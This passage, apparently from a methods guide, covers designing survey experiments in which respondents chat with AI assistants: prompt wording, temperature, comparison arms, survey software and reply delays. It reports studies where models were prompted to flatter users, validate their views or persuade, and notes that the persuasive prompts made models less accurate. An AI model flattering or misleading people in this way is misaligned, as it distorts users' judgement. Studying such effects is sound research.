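The system prompt is easy to hold constant because the researcher can send exactly the same characters every time. Mistakes usually come from the software that assembles the full input, which may insert, for example, today's date or the respondent's first answer. Hydari and Iqbal recommend freezing the assembled input if the researcher wants to repeat a run. Researchers can at least save the complete text sent with every message.

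Keeping a prompt's wording fixed does not remove the quirks of that wording. "Agree readily with the user" and "Be supportive of what the user says" seem to give the same instruction, but could lead the model to correct the user at quite different rates. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) scored twenty models by how often they chose one side when given two defensible courses of action. Changing the role, topic and other features of the task's framing shifted scores by more than 20% of the scale, although the ranking of the models held up. The paper also cites work by Brucks and Toubia in which GPT-4 picked the option in one slot up to 92% of the time. Only averaging over all 32 arrangements of the prompt solved that problem.

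The stable ranking is less reassuring for an experiment than for a benchmark. A correcting prompt will probably produce more corrections than an agreeable one under any sensible wording, but the study estimates the size of the difference, which may depend heavily on the wording. Researchers could test this by writing four or five versions of each prompt and randomly assigning respondents to one of them. The drawback is that each arm then contains several policies, and the main estimate is an average over them.

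### Whether a deterministic assistant is worth having

It is tempting to set the temperature to zero wherever possible, on the assumption that less randomness makes a cleaner experiment. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, argues against this for evals, tests that score a model on a list of questions. Take a true/false test that the model answers with a single token, and let $x_i$ be the probability that it answers question $i$ correctly. With one answer per question, the variance of the scores is

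$$\text{Var}(s) = \text{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[x(1-x)]$$

Here $\text{Var}(x)$ comes from differences between questions, and $\mathbb{E}[x(1-x)]$ comes from the random draw. Asking each question $K$ times and averaging the answers divides the draw's contribution by $K$ but leaves $\text{Var}(x)$ unchanged.

At temperature zero the model always gives the more probable answer, which rounds every $x_i$ to 0 or 1. Miller works through two cases, in which the probabilities at temperature 1 are spread evenly either between 0 and 1 or between 1/3 and 1.

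| | Spread from 0 to 1, $T=1$ | Same questions, $T=0$ | Spread from 1/3 to 1, $T=1$ | Same questions, $T=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Variance between questions | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/27 | 3/16 |
| Variance from the draw | 1/6 | 0 | 5/27 | 0 |
| Total with one answer per question | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/9 | 3/16 |

When the probabilities run from 0 to 1, temperature zero triples the variance between questions and does not change the mean. When they run from 1/3 to 1, it multiplies that variance by about five and raises the mean from 2/3 to 3/4, so the eval no longer measures the model's behaviour at temperature 1. In both cases, temperature zero turns randomness that the researcher could have averaged away into variation that repetition cannot reduce.

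The variance argument has less force for a live-chat study. Each respondent has only one conversation, and as the bottom row shows, the total variance with one answer per question does not rise in either case. (It matters more in piloting, where a researcher might send "It's Mercury" to the assistant 200 times to find out how often it objects. At temperature zero, this amounts to asking once.)

The shift in the mean, however, is a serious problem. In the hypothetical figures from the previous section, the agreeable assistant corrected 10% of the quick respondents and 60% of the askers, and the correcting assistant corrected 90% of both groups. Suppose that respondents of the same kind send the same messages and that each correction depends on a single token. At temperature zero, the agreeable assistant would correct all of the askers and none of the quick respondents, and the correcting assistant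 would correct everyone.

| Respondents | Effect of the correcting policy with random draws | Effect at temperature zero |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 40 points | 50 points |
| Askers | 18 points | 0 points |
| Sample with 80% quick respondents | 36 points | 40 points |
| Sample with 30% quick respondents | 25 points | 15 points |

Askers would get a correction in both arms, so the study would find no effect on them. Because the overall estimate rises in one sample and falls in the other, a researcher could not tell whether temperature zero had raised or lowered it.

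Real models show the same all-or-nothing pattern. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, gave four models coding, mathematics and reasoning questions, typically collecting 1,500 answers per question at each of many temperatures. At temperature zero, with other sources of randomness removed, a model solves a given question either every time or never. Models never solve some fairly easy questions at zero but often solve them with a small amount of randomness. A model's behaviour at zero can therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour just above zero.

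Determinism can also make a study's estimate depend on the peculiarities of one text. Suppose all 500 respondents in an arm type just "Mercury", and the effects of the possible replies on confidence have a standard deviation of 3 points (a hypothetical figure). At temperature zero, everyone reads the same reply. If that reply is unusually convincing, the estimate will be off by perhaps 3 points however many people take part. With 500 separate draws, the typical error from this source is $3/\sqrt{500}$, or about 0.13 points. The section "Sample size and standard errors when every conversation differs" covers how such variation enters the standard error.

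Random draws are also useful because they create a small randomised experiment within the arm. If two respondents' conversations have been identical so far, chance decides which reply each gets next. Setting the temperature to zero largely removes this randomness.

Miller makes an exception for researchers who want to study the model at the new temperature. A company whose assistant runs at temperature zero should test it at zero. Determinism also makes it easier to find bugs in the survey software. But when a study is about an assistant that people already use, it makes sense to keep the settings those people get.

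### What a deterministic model leaves to the respondent

Suppose the researcher fixes the random draw $u$ and the model and settings $v$ in the first section's formula for a reply, $f_v(s, h, u)$. Everyone in an arm has the same system prompt $s$, so replies can differ only because of the conversation so far, $h$. Even if respondents chose from just ten possible messages at each of three turns, a deterministic assistant could produce $10^3 = 1{,}000$ different conversations, twice the number of people in an arm. With free typing, almost every transcript will be unique.

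Determinism even makes these differences between conversations harder to interpret. When the model's replies are sampled at random, a respondent may get a blunt reply partly by chance. With a deterministic assistant, a respondent gets a blunt reply only because of what they typed, so respondents' own messages account for all of the difference between blunt and gentle conversations.

Making conversations more alike therefore means restricting what one or both sides can write. The table shows how the options might look in the running study.

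| Protocol | What respondents meet | Main gain | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text | A paragraph in which an assistant agrees or disagrees with someone | Everyone in an arm reads the same words | Respondents take no part in a conversation |
| Scripted branches | Buttons such as "Are you sure?", each leading to a prepared reply | The researcher can read every possible conversation in advance | Respondents can say only what the researcher anticipated |
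| Finite set of allowed messages | Free typing, after which the model chooses one of, say, 20 prepared replies | The researcher has approved every sentence | Some replies will not fit what the respondent wrote |
| Fixed opening, then free chat | The same first message for everyone in the arm, then a live conversation | The arm has one exact text in common | Everything after the opening can vary |
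| Free chat under a system prompt | A live conversation from the start | It is closest to ordinary use of an assistant | Control over the words is loose throughout |

Scripted branches bring the study close to a vignette experiment. With four buttons at each of three turns, there are only 64 paths, and readers can inspect them all in an appendix. But respondents still choose their own path, so comparing people who clicked "Are you sure?" with people who did not is misleading, because the two groups may have differed before the chat began.

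If replies come from a finite set of prepared messages, the software can choose at random whenever two of them would fit, and record the probabilities it used. The researcher can then estimate the effect of a particular message in the middle of a conversation. Free chat doesn't allow this, because the choice of message ordinarily depends on what the respondent said before. The design suits a theory about specific arguments or tones, but it would not have suited the conspiracy study by Costello and colleagues, where participants brought their own evidence.

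A researcher can also let the model choose its own wording and change its instructions at set points, as the toolkit by Banks and colleagues allows. For example, the assistant might listen for one turn and object in the next. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error if software rewrites the system prompt during a chat and then sends back the model's earlier reasoning. The software has to add the new instruction as a further message instead.

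### The same dispute about human interviewers

Survey methodologists faced this choice long before language models, because interviewers also vary what they say. In standardised interviewing, the interviewer reads each question exactly as written. If a respondent asks what a word means, the interviewer gives a neutral reply such as "whatever it means to you". The aim is to give everyone the same stimulus, so that differences between answers reflect differences between respondents.

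Suchman and Jordan (1990), in *Interactional Troubles in Face-to-Face Survey Interviews*, used videotaped interviews to argue that respondents who hear the same wording may answer different questions. People normally work out what a question means by talking about it, but standardised interviews do not allow this.

Schober and Conrad (1997), in *Does Conversational Interviewing Reduce Survey Measurement Error?*, tested the argument by having respondents answer government survey questions about fictional situations. The researchers had written the situations, so they knew the correct answers. Some interviewers followed the standardised rules, while others could explain the official definitions in their own words. When a situation clearly fitted the definition, respondents were right 97% of the time with standardised interviewers and 98% with conversational ones. When the fit was unclear, such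 as whether buying a floor lamp counted as buying household furniture, the figures were 28% and 87%. The conversational interviews took much longer.

Chatbots have since taken over part of the interviewer's job, and their flexibility can both improve answers and bias them. Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, randomly assigned 1,800 participants in a web survey to versions of a chatbot that could ask them to elaborate on open-ended answers and check with them how to categorise those answers. Probing produced more detailed and informative answers but made the experience slightly worse for participants. Participants also tended to accept the categories the chatbot suggested, which led to some false positives.

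The precedent favours flexibility when the purpose of talking is to establish a shared meaning. In a live-chat experiment, however, the conversation is usually the treatment, so flexibility can change the treatment. One respondent in the correcting arm may get a short objection, while another gets the objection, a lesson on the atmosphere of Venus and a compliment. This variation is harmless in a study of the policy as a whole, but in a study of disagreement it mixes the effect of the objection with the effects of the added material.

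Schober and Conrad's conversational interviewers had to convey official definitions but could choose the words. The running study could similarly require its correcting assistant to state in every correction that Venus is hotter because its thick atmosphere traps heat, and forbid further facts and praise. The assistant could otherwise answer each respondent in its own words. The facts that respondents receive would then vary much less, although the model may not always follow these instructions, and the chat would be less realistic because ordinary assistants volunteer more than they are asked for.

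## Choosing what the chat is compared with

Requiring the correcting assistant to give everyone the same fact makes the conversations in its arm more alike, but they may still differ from the agreeable assistant's conversations in more than disagreement. For example, the correcting assistant may write longer replies or sound more like an expert, and either could lead people to revise their answers. The conclusions a study can support therefore depend heavily on what the researcher compares the chat with.

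### Information equivalence

Vignettes have a similar problem. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, use the example of a survey that tests whether people are more reluctant to attack a democracy. Some respondents read that a country developing nuclear weapons is a democracy and others that it is not, and all of them say whether they would support attacking it. But respondents who read "democracy" may also picture a richer country that trades with the United States, and hesitate for those reasons.

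A manipulation is information equivalent if it changes beliefs only about the feature that the researcher means to change. Let $B_i(z)$ be what respondent $i$ believes about a background feature, such as the country's wealth, in arm $z$. The assumption is that for every respondent

$$B_i(1) = B_i(0)$$

Random assignment cannot guarantee this, because it balances the people in the two arms but not what they infer from the text. If the assumption fails, the difference between arms is still the effect of reading one text rather than the other, but it may be a poor estimate of the effect of believing that a country is democratic.

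Dafoe and colleagues tested the assumption by asking 3,080 Americans about ten background features of the country, including its region, wealth and oil reserves. They asked about the country as it was ten years earlier, so that respondents would not treat these features as consequences of democracy. With the simplest vignette, beliefs about all ten features differed between arms, in the direction one would expect from real countries. Such comparisons are called placebo tests, because a manipulation that worked as intended would not affect the answers.

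### What else a system prompt changes

The researcher writes every word of a vignette, so unintended differences between conditions come only from what respondents read into it. In a chat, they can also come from the replies themselves, because a system prompt also changes features that the researcher never mentioned. Models learn from human writing, in which candour probably often comes with length, coolness and technical detail, so an instruction to be candid can also make the replies longer, less warm and more technical.

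Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) measured such side effects in *Just the Facts*. They took the debunking prompt from their 2024 study of conspiracy beliefs and changed one instruction at a time, with 1,290 participants across eight versions. A model rated the assistant's first message in each conversation, and the researchers counted words and factual claims. The table compares three versions with the standard prompt, in standard deviations (SD) unless another unit is given.

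| Changed instruction | Intended difference | Other differences |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade without evidence or reasoning | 1.90 SD less factual rebuttal | 1.83 SD more stories and metaphors, 0.58 SD more appeals to harm and empathy |
| Keep replies as short as possible | 52% fewer words | 32% fewer factual claims, 1.12 SD less rapport |
| Inform and don't persuade | No stated aim of persuading | 1.42 SD less rapport |

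Belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 10.9 points out of 100 with the standard prompt and by only 3.8 points without facts. It is natural to conclude that facts did the work, and the other versions support this, because belief fell about as much when the assistant was brief or showed less rapport. But Costello and colleagues caution that the no-facts prompt removed a bundle of features, including citations and precision, and not facts alone. (Separating such bundles inside the transcripts is a matter for "Using the transcripts as behavioural data".)

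A respondent whom the correcting assistant contradicts may infer that it is a newer or better model and change her answer for that reason. This doesn't matter to a company choosing between the two assistants, because its users will make the same inferences. It is a problem for a paper that claims disagreement itself changed people's minds, because the inference about the model may have changed them instead.

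### Narrowing the difference between two prompts

Using the same prompt for both chats and changing a single instruction keeps the researcher from adding other differences by accident, but the model's replies can still differ in more than one way. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study of sycophantic advice, the two prompts were identical except that one also told the model to help participants "feel confident in the way they're leaning". That instruction increased flattery as well as agreement.

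Both prompts in the running study could therefore tell the model to reply in 40 to 60 words, give exactly one fact about the planets, and offer no compliments. This resembles what Dafoe and colleagues call covariate control, in which a vignette states background details so that respondents don't have to guess them. When they specified the country's trade and alliances, respondents' beliefs about those features became more similar across arms, though rarely identical. Large differences remained in beliefs about religion and oil, which the vignette did not mention. Similarly, prompts that share rules about length and compliments may still produce chats that differ in tone.

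A pretest shows how well the rules work. The researcher sends both assistants the same scripted messages a few hundred times and compares the replies on features that should not differ. The results might look like this (all figures are hypothetical):

| Average reply | Agreeable, original prompt | Correcting, original prompt | Agreeable, shared rules | Correcting, shared rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
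| Words | 38 | 91 | 47 | 52 |
| Facts about the planets | 0.3 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Replies with a compliment | 72% | 20% | 6% | 3% |
| Expertise, as rated by readers (1–7) | 3.9 | 5.6 | 4.4 | 5.0 |

The shared rules remove most of the differences in length and content. The difference in apparent expertise shrinks but does not disappear, perhaps because correcting people sounds expert whatever the wording. The researcher should report the remaining difference with a confidence interval, because a nonsignificant result in a small pretest is weak evidence that there is no difference.

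The main survey can include placebo questions too, but they must concern something that disagreement would not change. Asking whether the assistant seemed competent is a poor choice, since people may reasonably judge an assistant's competence by whether it agrees with them. A better question is when respondents think the company released the model. If those in the correcting arm guess a later date, they have inferred more from the chat than the researcher intended.

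Features that won't stay constant can become treatments of their own. In a factorial design, the researcher varies two or more features independently, so that every combination occurs. The running study could cross agreeing or disagreeing with giving or withholding the fact about Venus's atmosphere, with 250 respondents in each of four arms. The average effect of disagreement would still compare 500 people with 500, with the same standard error of 1.26 points. Whether disagreement works better with the fact than without it is harder to estimate, because that question compares two differences:

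$$\sqrt{4 \times \frac{20^2}{250}} \approx 2.53$$

One of the four combinations is also awkward, because an assistant that endorses Mercury and then explains why Venus is so hot may seem confused to respondents.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* includes a factorial experiment with fixed texts. Its 804 participants imagined themselves in a personal conflict and read an AI reply that either took their side or said they were in the wrong. A model wrote the critical replies in the style of the supportive ones, then wrote a friendlier, more casual version of each reply. Whether the reply took their side strongly affected how right participants felt they were, but its friendliness did not.

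The most effective remedy in the experiment by Dafoe and colleagues was to make the feature look accidental. In one version of their vignette, an officer shot at the president of a fragile democracy. Either the president died and the army took over, or the president survived and the country stayed democratic. Since luck decided the outcome, respondents had less reason to infer anything else about the country, and most of the differences in background beliefs shrank. A chat study could similarly tell everyone that a coin toss decides whether the assistant will support or challenge their answer. Participants would then have no reason to take a challenge as a sign of a better model, but they would also have no reason to take it as a sign that their answer was wrong. The study would therefore measure the effect of disagreement that people know to be arbitrary.

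### Five possible comparisons

In the designs above, everyone discusses the same topic with the same model. A researcher can also compare the chat with something quite different.

| Comparison arm | What differs from the main chat | A question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| No chat | The content, the time spent and the experience of using an AI | Should we offer people this assistant at all? |
| Chat on an unrelated topic | The content, including time spent thinking about the topic | Does discussing this topic with the assistant change minds? |
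| Static message written by the model | The exchange, and usually the amount of text and time | Does conversation add anything to reading? |
| Same model with an opposite instruction | The instruction and whatever else it changes | Which of two assistants has the larger effect? |
| Human partner | Everything that distinguishes this model from these people | How does the assistant compare with a person? |

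### Why opposite instructions are not enough

The running study compares two opposite instructions. Suppose average confidence is 64 in the agreeable arm and 60 in the correcting arm (hypothetical figures). If people who had no chat would average 60, only the agreeable chat had an effect, and it raised confidence. If they would average 64, only the correcting chat had an effect, and it lowered confidence. If they would average 56, both chats raised it. The difference between the arms is four points in all three cases.

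*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* reports a live study in which people discussed conflicts from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One system prompt told the model to treat their actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". On seven-point scales, people who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right, and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship, than those who talked to the harsh one. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that this comparison does not show the effect of talking to an AI rather than deciding alone. The sycophantic version may have made people self-righteous, or the harsh one may have made them contrite. The sycophantic version endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models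 do, so the harsh one is less familiar.

*Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (Bermudez Schettino, Dasmeh and Brinkmann, 2026) describes the design of Walter's 2025 study of political polarisation. Participants talked to GPT-4o for six minutes about American support for Ukraine. In the treatment arm the model encouraged a centrist position, and in the control arm it validated participants' existing views and reinforced their confidence in them. Polarisation on the issue was lower in the treatment arm, and a weaker difference remained a month later, though only some participants responded to the follow-up. Part of the difference between the arms may have arisen because the control conversation increased polarisation.

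Adding a no-chat arm to a comparison of two chat arms can change the conclusion. In the study by Conlon and Schwardmann, the baseline model reduced the gap between people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chat. The more sycophantic model left the gap roughly unchanged, reducing it by only 0.03, which was not significantly different from zero. With only the two chat arms, the researchers would have found a gap 0.18 standard deviations larger with the sycophantic model and might have concluded that sycophantic AI polarises people.

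Some researchers use a neutral assistant as the middle arm, but an ordinary model without special instructions may not be neutral. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that models already lean towards sycophancy. Its neutral arm therefore needed a second request to the model to remove validating language from each reply before participants saw it. Researchers studying the assistants people actually use would leave that language in.

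### No chat, or a chat about something else

A no-chat arm gives the most practical answer, because people outside the study can also decide without an assistant. But respondents who chat spend longer on the question, put their reasons into words and use a technology that may impress or annoy them, and any of these could explain a difference between the arms. Conlon and Schwardmann examined the extra time and found that the chat's effect was no larger in tasks where people deliberated longer.

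Giving the control group a chat on an unrelated topic holds more of the experience constant. The 2024 conspiracy study, whose two experiments had more than 2,000 participants, established this design. Participants in both arms had three rounds of conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, but only those in the treatment arm discussed their conspiracy theory. The treatment substantially reduced belief in the theory, and the effect was still present two months later.

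In the 2026 follow-up, Costello and colleagues randomly assigned control participants to discuss one of three topics: the American medical system, firefighters, or cats and dogs. Using several topics makes the result less dependent on any one of them. This helps because no topic is certain to be neutral, and a complaint about hospitals, for example, might strengthen a belief about vaccines. The experiment had 903 participants and used GPT-5.2. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the debunking conversation and by 1.4 points after the unrelated one.

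Those 1.4 points show why a before-and-after measure cannot replace a control arm. The study admitted only people who rated their belief at 50 or higher, and some of them had probably rated it higher that day than they usually would. Their second rating would tend to be lower even without treatment, which is called regression to the mean.

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had another reason to choose an unrelated chat in *DeliberationBench*. Six of their twelve policy topics were about how chatbots should behave, so merely using a chatbot could have changed people's views. Each of the 4,088 American participants used one of six models and was given one topic. Three quarters discussed the policy, and the rest chatted about travel. The researchers compared shifts in opinion with those from earlier deliberative polls, in which ordinary citizens had discussed the same proposals with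 each other and questioned experts. Opinions tended to move in the same direction as in the polls after the policy chats, but not after the travel chats.

Opinions also became more spread out after the policy chats, a statistically significant change. But the difference from the travel arm was not significant ($p = 0.07$), so the greater spread may not have come from discussing policy.

If the control group chats about an unrelated topic such as travel, time spent thinking about the question could still explain the effect. Only respondents who discuss Mercury spend several minutes thinking about planets, and some of them might have corrected themselves without the assistant's help. A fairer control for this would ask respondents to explain their answer in a text box, without receiving a reply. The conspiracy studies partly deal with the problem by having everyone write out their evidence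 before the chat.

The comparison arms also differ in how much work they require. In the 2026 experiment, 5.1% of participants dropped out of the debunking conversation, 2.4% out of the unrelated one and 0.8% out of an arm that received a single message. If the most stubborn people leave a demanding chat, those who remain will look easier to persuade. Costello and colleagues repeated the analysis assuming that nobody who left had changed their mind. The debunking conversation still reduced belief by 12.5 points more than the unrelated one, so dropout could explain little of the effect.

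### A message to read

Comparing the chat with a static message written by the model tests whether conversation adds to the effect. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, in which models argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of chatting. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5.

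Costello and colleagues found a similar figure for conspiracy beliefs. A single message that answered the participant's own reasons had an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect, with a 95% interval from 58% to 101%. So in both studies most of the effect occurred without any back-and-forth, although conversation probably adds something.

Even that addition may not come from the back-and-forth. The British conversations lasted nine minutes on average, much longer than it takes to read 200 words, and contained more arguments. To isolate the exchange, a researcher could match each person in the static arm with someone in the chat arm who had the same initial opinion, and show them everything the assistant wrote to that person. Both arms would then read the same text, but only the chat arm would have prompted it. Some replies would seem odd to a reader who hadn't asked the questions, though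 less so if the researcher also showed the other person's messages.

### Comparing models and strategies

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared conversations with one another. They tested 19 models and randomly assigned each persuasive conversation one of eight strategies, such as storytelling or moral reframing. The reference strategy was a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. A prompt that emphasised facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. It also made the models less accurate, so "giving people more information" would be too favourable a description of this treatment.

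The choice of model mattered at least as much as the choice of strategy. Two releases of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points in a direct comparison. A researcher who tested the information prompt on one release and the basic prompt on the other could easily have mistaken a model effect for a strategy effect. Randomising model and strategy independently prevents this.

Hewitt and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant overall differences between their six models. Their models discussed policies without instructions to persuade, which may explain why the choice of model mattered less. A study that uses only one model or one wording of the prompt cannot show whether its result is typical. The section "Sample size and standard errors when every conversation differs" covers how using several models or wordings affects the analysis.

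### A human partner

The result of comparing a model with a person depends on which people take part and what they know. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) had 820 Americans debate topics such as whether to keep the penny, against either GPT-4 or another participant. In half of the conditions, one side received the opponent's age, gender, politics and other personal details. Compared with debating a person who lacked these details, debating GPT-4 with them increased the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81.7%. When GPT-4 lacked the details, the increase was 21.3%, which was not statistically significant.

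The human opponents were crowdworkers with a few minutes to type their arguments. Professional campaigners might have done better. GPT-4 had the advantage of fluent writing and broad knowledge, and the time limits probably suited it too. The comparison therefore measures how GPT-4 performed against crowdworkers under these time limits, and does not isolate the effect of the opponent being human.

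A human arm also complicates the statistics. Each human debate produced outcomes for two participants who were part of each other's treatment, so their answers are not independent in the way that answers from two separate chats with a model can be.

### What respondents know about their partner

Participants in that study learned only afterwards whether they had debated a person or a machine. Telling them beforehand would have mixed the effect of how the opponent argued with the effect of participants' attitudes to AI, which could still happen with participants who guessed. Researchers could separate the two effects by varying both the partner and the label, though two of the four combinations would involve deceiving participants.

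What participants are told about the chat is part of the treatment, even when the same model writes every reply. Its effect probably depends on what it reveals. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues of studies published up to October 2025, cites work by Teigen and colleagues in which labelling political arguments as AI-generated could make them less persuasive. But in Boissin and colleagues' version of the conspiracy study, people who believed they were talking to a human expert changed their minds about as much as people who knew they were talking to an AI.

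Costello and colleagues tested a different disclosure by warning some participants that the AI would try to change their minds. Belief fell by 9.1 points with the warning and by 10.9 with the standard introduction, which presented the AI as neutral. Neither the warning nor presenting the conversation as a debate made a detectable difference. But with about 130 people in each of these arms, the study could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points, more than half of the whole effect. If the warning had weakened persuasion by a quarter, the study would probably have missed it.

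Across three of the conspiracy experiments, the treatment effect was about 2.1 points larger for each additional point on a seven-point scale of trust in AI. People with low trust still changed their beliefs by 10.7 points more than the control group, so persuasion did not depend on deference to the AI.

Ethical requirements limit how far a researcher can vary all this. Bermudez Schettino and colleagues recommend that consent forms say clearly that participants will talk to a language model, and note that withholding this requires explicit approval from an ethics committee. They also cite Bail's warning that disclosure may lead people to react to the idea of AI more than to the conversation. That is a serious problem for a study using a model to imitate a person, but much less of one for the running study, which is about how people respond to an AI assistant.

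For that study, it makes sense to give both arms the same introduction and publish its exact wording. "You will now discuss your answer with an AI assistant" is a reasonable choice. "An AI assistant will now check your answer" would make the agreeable assistant's "Right" sound like a fact-checker's verdict, and could raise confidence in Mercury far more than the same reply would in an ordinary chat.

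## Running the chat inside the survey

The comparison depends on the wording of the prompts and the introduction, and on software that has to send each respondent to the right assistant and then back to the survey. Technical failures that are more common in one arm than in the other can bias the result, just as a badly chosen comparison can.

### One respondent's path

Suppose Sam joins the running study from an online panel. The steps below follow the design of DiSCoKit, the toolkit by Banks and colleagues, with Qualtrics as the survey platform.

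1. Sam opens the survey. Qualtrics creates a random ID for him, and he consents to take part.
2. He answers the background questions and names Mercury as the hottest planet.
3. Qualtrics randomly assigns him to an arm and saves a code for it, say 2, in his survey record.
4. When he reaches the chat page, a short script sends his ID and the code to the chat server, a separate program that the research team runs.
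5. The server looks up code 2 in a settings file, finds the correcting assistant's system prompt and opens a chat window inside the survey page.
6. Sam types a message. The server sends the system prompt and the conversation so far to the model, shows him the reply, and logs both messages with the time, his ID and the code.
7. Sam moves on to the next page, where Qualtrics asks him about the planet again and records his confidence.
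8. After data collection, the researcher uses the IDs to match the chat log to the survey answers.

The survey platform should assign people to arms, as in step 3, after the baseline questions and just before the chat. People who leave earlier have no arm, so they cannot make the arms differ. If the chat server made the assignment, people whose chat window never loaded would also have no recorded arm, but these failures might be more common in one arm. In an experiment on response delays by Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, 34 of the 343 people who finished the survey had no valid chat log because the handover to the chat sometimes failed as the page loaded. The researchers knew which conditions these people were in, so they could check that the failures were unrelated to condition.

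The chat server should log the arm as well as the survey, because a mismatch between the two records shows that someone talked to the wrong assistant. A neutral code for the arm is safer than a word like "agreeable", which a respondent might see in the chat window's address. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) also recommends documenting the randomisation software, its seed and the allocation ratio, and using pilot data to test how records are matched.

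### Choosing a tool

Bermudez Schettino and colleagues compare their tool, Simple Chat, with several others, including SCALE, built for the experiment platform oTree, and the Qualtrics template from the 2024 conspiracy study. Another option is *surveychat*, a web application that researchers configure in a single file.

| Tool | Where it runs | What the researcher can control | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
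| DiSCoKit | Qualtrics, or other platforms that allow JavaScript | A prompt for each arm, and new instructions on each survey page | Every message with its time, ID and arm, and which instructions were active |
| Simple Chat | Any platform that can embed a web page | The model, a prompt for each arm or respondent, who writes first, and limits on turns and length | Every message with its time, the system prompt, IDs and the amount of text processed |
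| Costello template | Qualtrics | The prompt, the number of rounds and the length | The conversation, within the survey data |
| SCALE | oTree, or a page of its own | The prompt, and limits on messages and length | The conversation, in an Amazon database |
| surveychat | Embedded in a survey, or on a page of its own | A model and a prompt for each arm | A transcript that respondents paste into the survey themselves |

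The Costello template keeps conversations and answers in one file, so the researcher doesn't have to match records, but it only works in Qualtrics. The surveychat server doesn't store conversations, which helps with privacy, but a respondent who abandons the chat leaves no transcript. The transcripts contain only roles, messages and times, so if surveychat also assigns the arm, the researcher needs another way to find out which arm each respondent was in. The surveychat demo has a different passcode for each chatbot, so a survey could assign the arm itself and show each respondent the matching passcode.

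### Running both arms at the same time

If the survey randomises each person on arrival, both arms fill throughout data collection. A model update, a busy server or a provider outage then affects both arms, as does any difference between people who take surveys during the day and those who take them in the evening.

Arms that run at the same time can still fail separately. If they use models from different providers, an outage may stop only one of them. Faults can also affect only some versions of a survey. In the first study of *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues used a model during the survey to classify whether each participant had described a conspiracy belief. For about the first 20 hours, the request to the model failed in just two of the arms. The researchers later classified most of the affected answers but had to exclude the 47 that remained unclassified.

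It makes sense to use the same code for every arm and to monitor errors, completion and delays by arm from the first hour. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends setting thresholds in advance for reviewing or pausing data collection.

### Delay as part of the stimulus

A vignette appears as soon as the page loads, but a model needs time to reply. Many chat tools shorten the wait by streaming, which means showing text as the model generates it. In November 2026, Bermudez Schettino and colleagues published measurements of how long Simple Chat users wait for the first text to appear. They tested GPT-5.1 through two providers and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash through a third, with up to 20 chats at once. The table gives the range of waiting times across these set-ups.

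| Wait for the first text | With streaming | Without streaming |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.55 to 2.04 seconds | 1.29 to 3.09 seconds |
| 95th percentile | 0.67 to 20.30 seconds | 3.52 to 16.95 seconds |

One reply in twenty takes longer than the 95th percentile wait, which was 20 seconds in the slowest set-up. If long waits occur independently, about 14% of respondents who receive three replies will wait longer than the 95th percentile at least once. Streaming shortened the typical wait but did not always shorten the longest ones. Delay depended mainly on the model and provider, and hardly at all on the number of simultaneous chats or the device.

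Two arms that use different models will usually have different delays. Arms that use the same model may also differ if one prompt leads to longer replies or more reasoning beforehand. Without streaming, respondents wait until the model finishes the reply, so a longer reply appears later. Streaming removes most of that difference in the first wait, but a longer reply still takes longer to finish. Simple Chat displays one character every 20 milliseconds by default, and complete replies took a median of 12.5 to 16.1 seconds to appear.

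In the hypothetical pretest from the previous section, the original prompts produced replies of 38 words from the agreeable assistant and 91 words from the correcting one. At about six characters a word, the replies would take 4.6 and 10.9 seconds to display. Over three replies, people in the correcting arm would spend 19 seconds longer watching text appear. With the shared rules, which brought the replies to 47 and 52 words, the difference would be about two seconds.

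Respondents may draw conclusions about the assistant from how long it takes to reply. Tan and colleagues gave 240 people writing or advice tasks and randomly assigned them to an assistant that began replying after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. On a seven-point scale, people rated the thoughtfulness of the replies 5.8 with the 2-second delay and 6.1 with either longer delay. Of the 140 who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking, while others suspected a technical fault. The delay had no detectable effect on trust or on how many messages people sent.

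These effects are small given the large differences in delay, and nobody in that experiment was told they were wrong. Still, an assistant that corrects people could seem more thoughtful just because it takes longer to reply. Delay also matters if the chat has a time limit. When Banks and colleagues piloted a five-minute writing task, their first model was so slow that participants struggled to finish, so the researchers switched to a faster one. If only one arm had used the slow model, its participants would have had fewer exchanges as well as longer waits.

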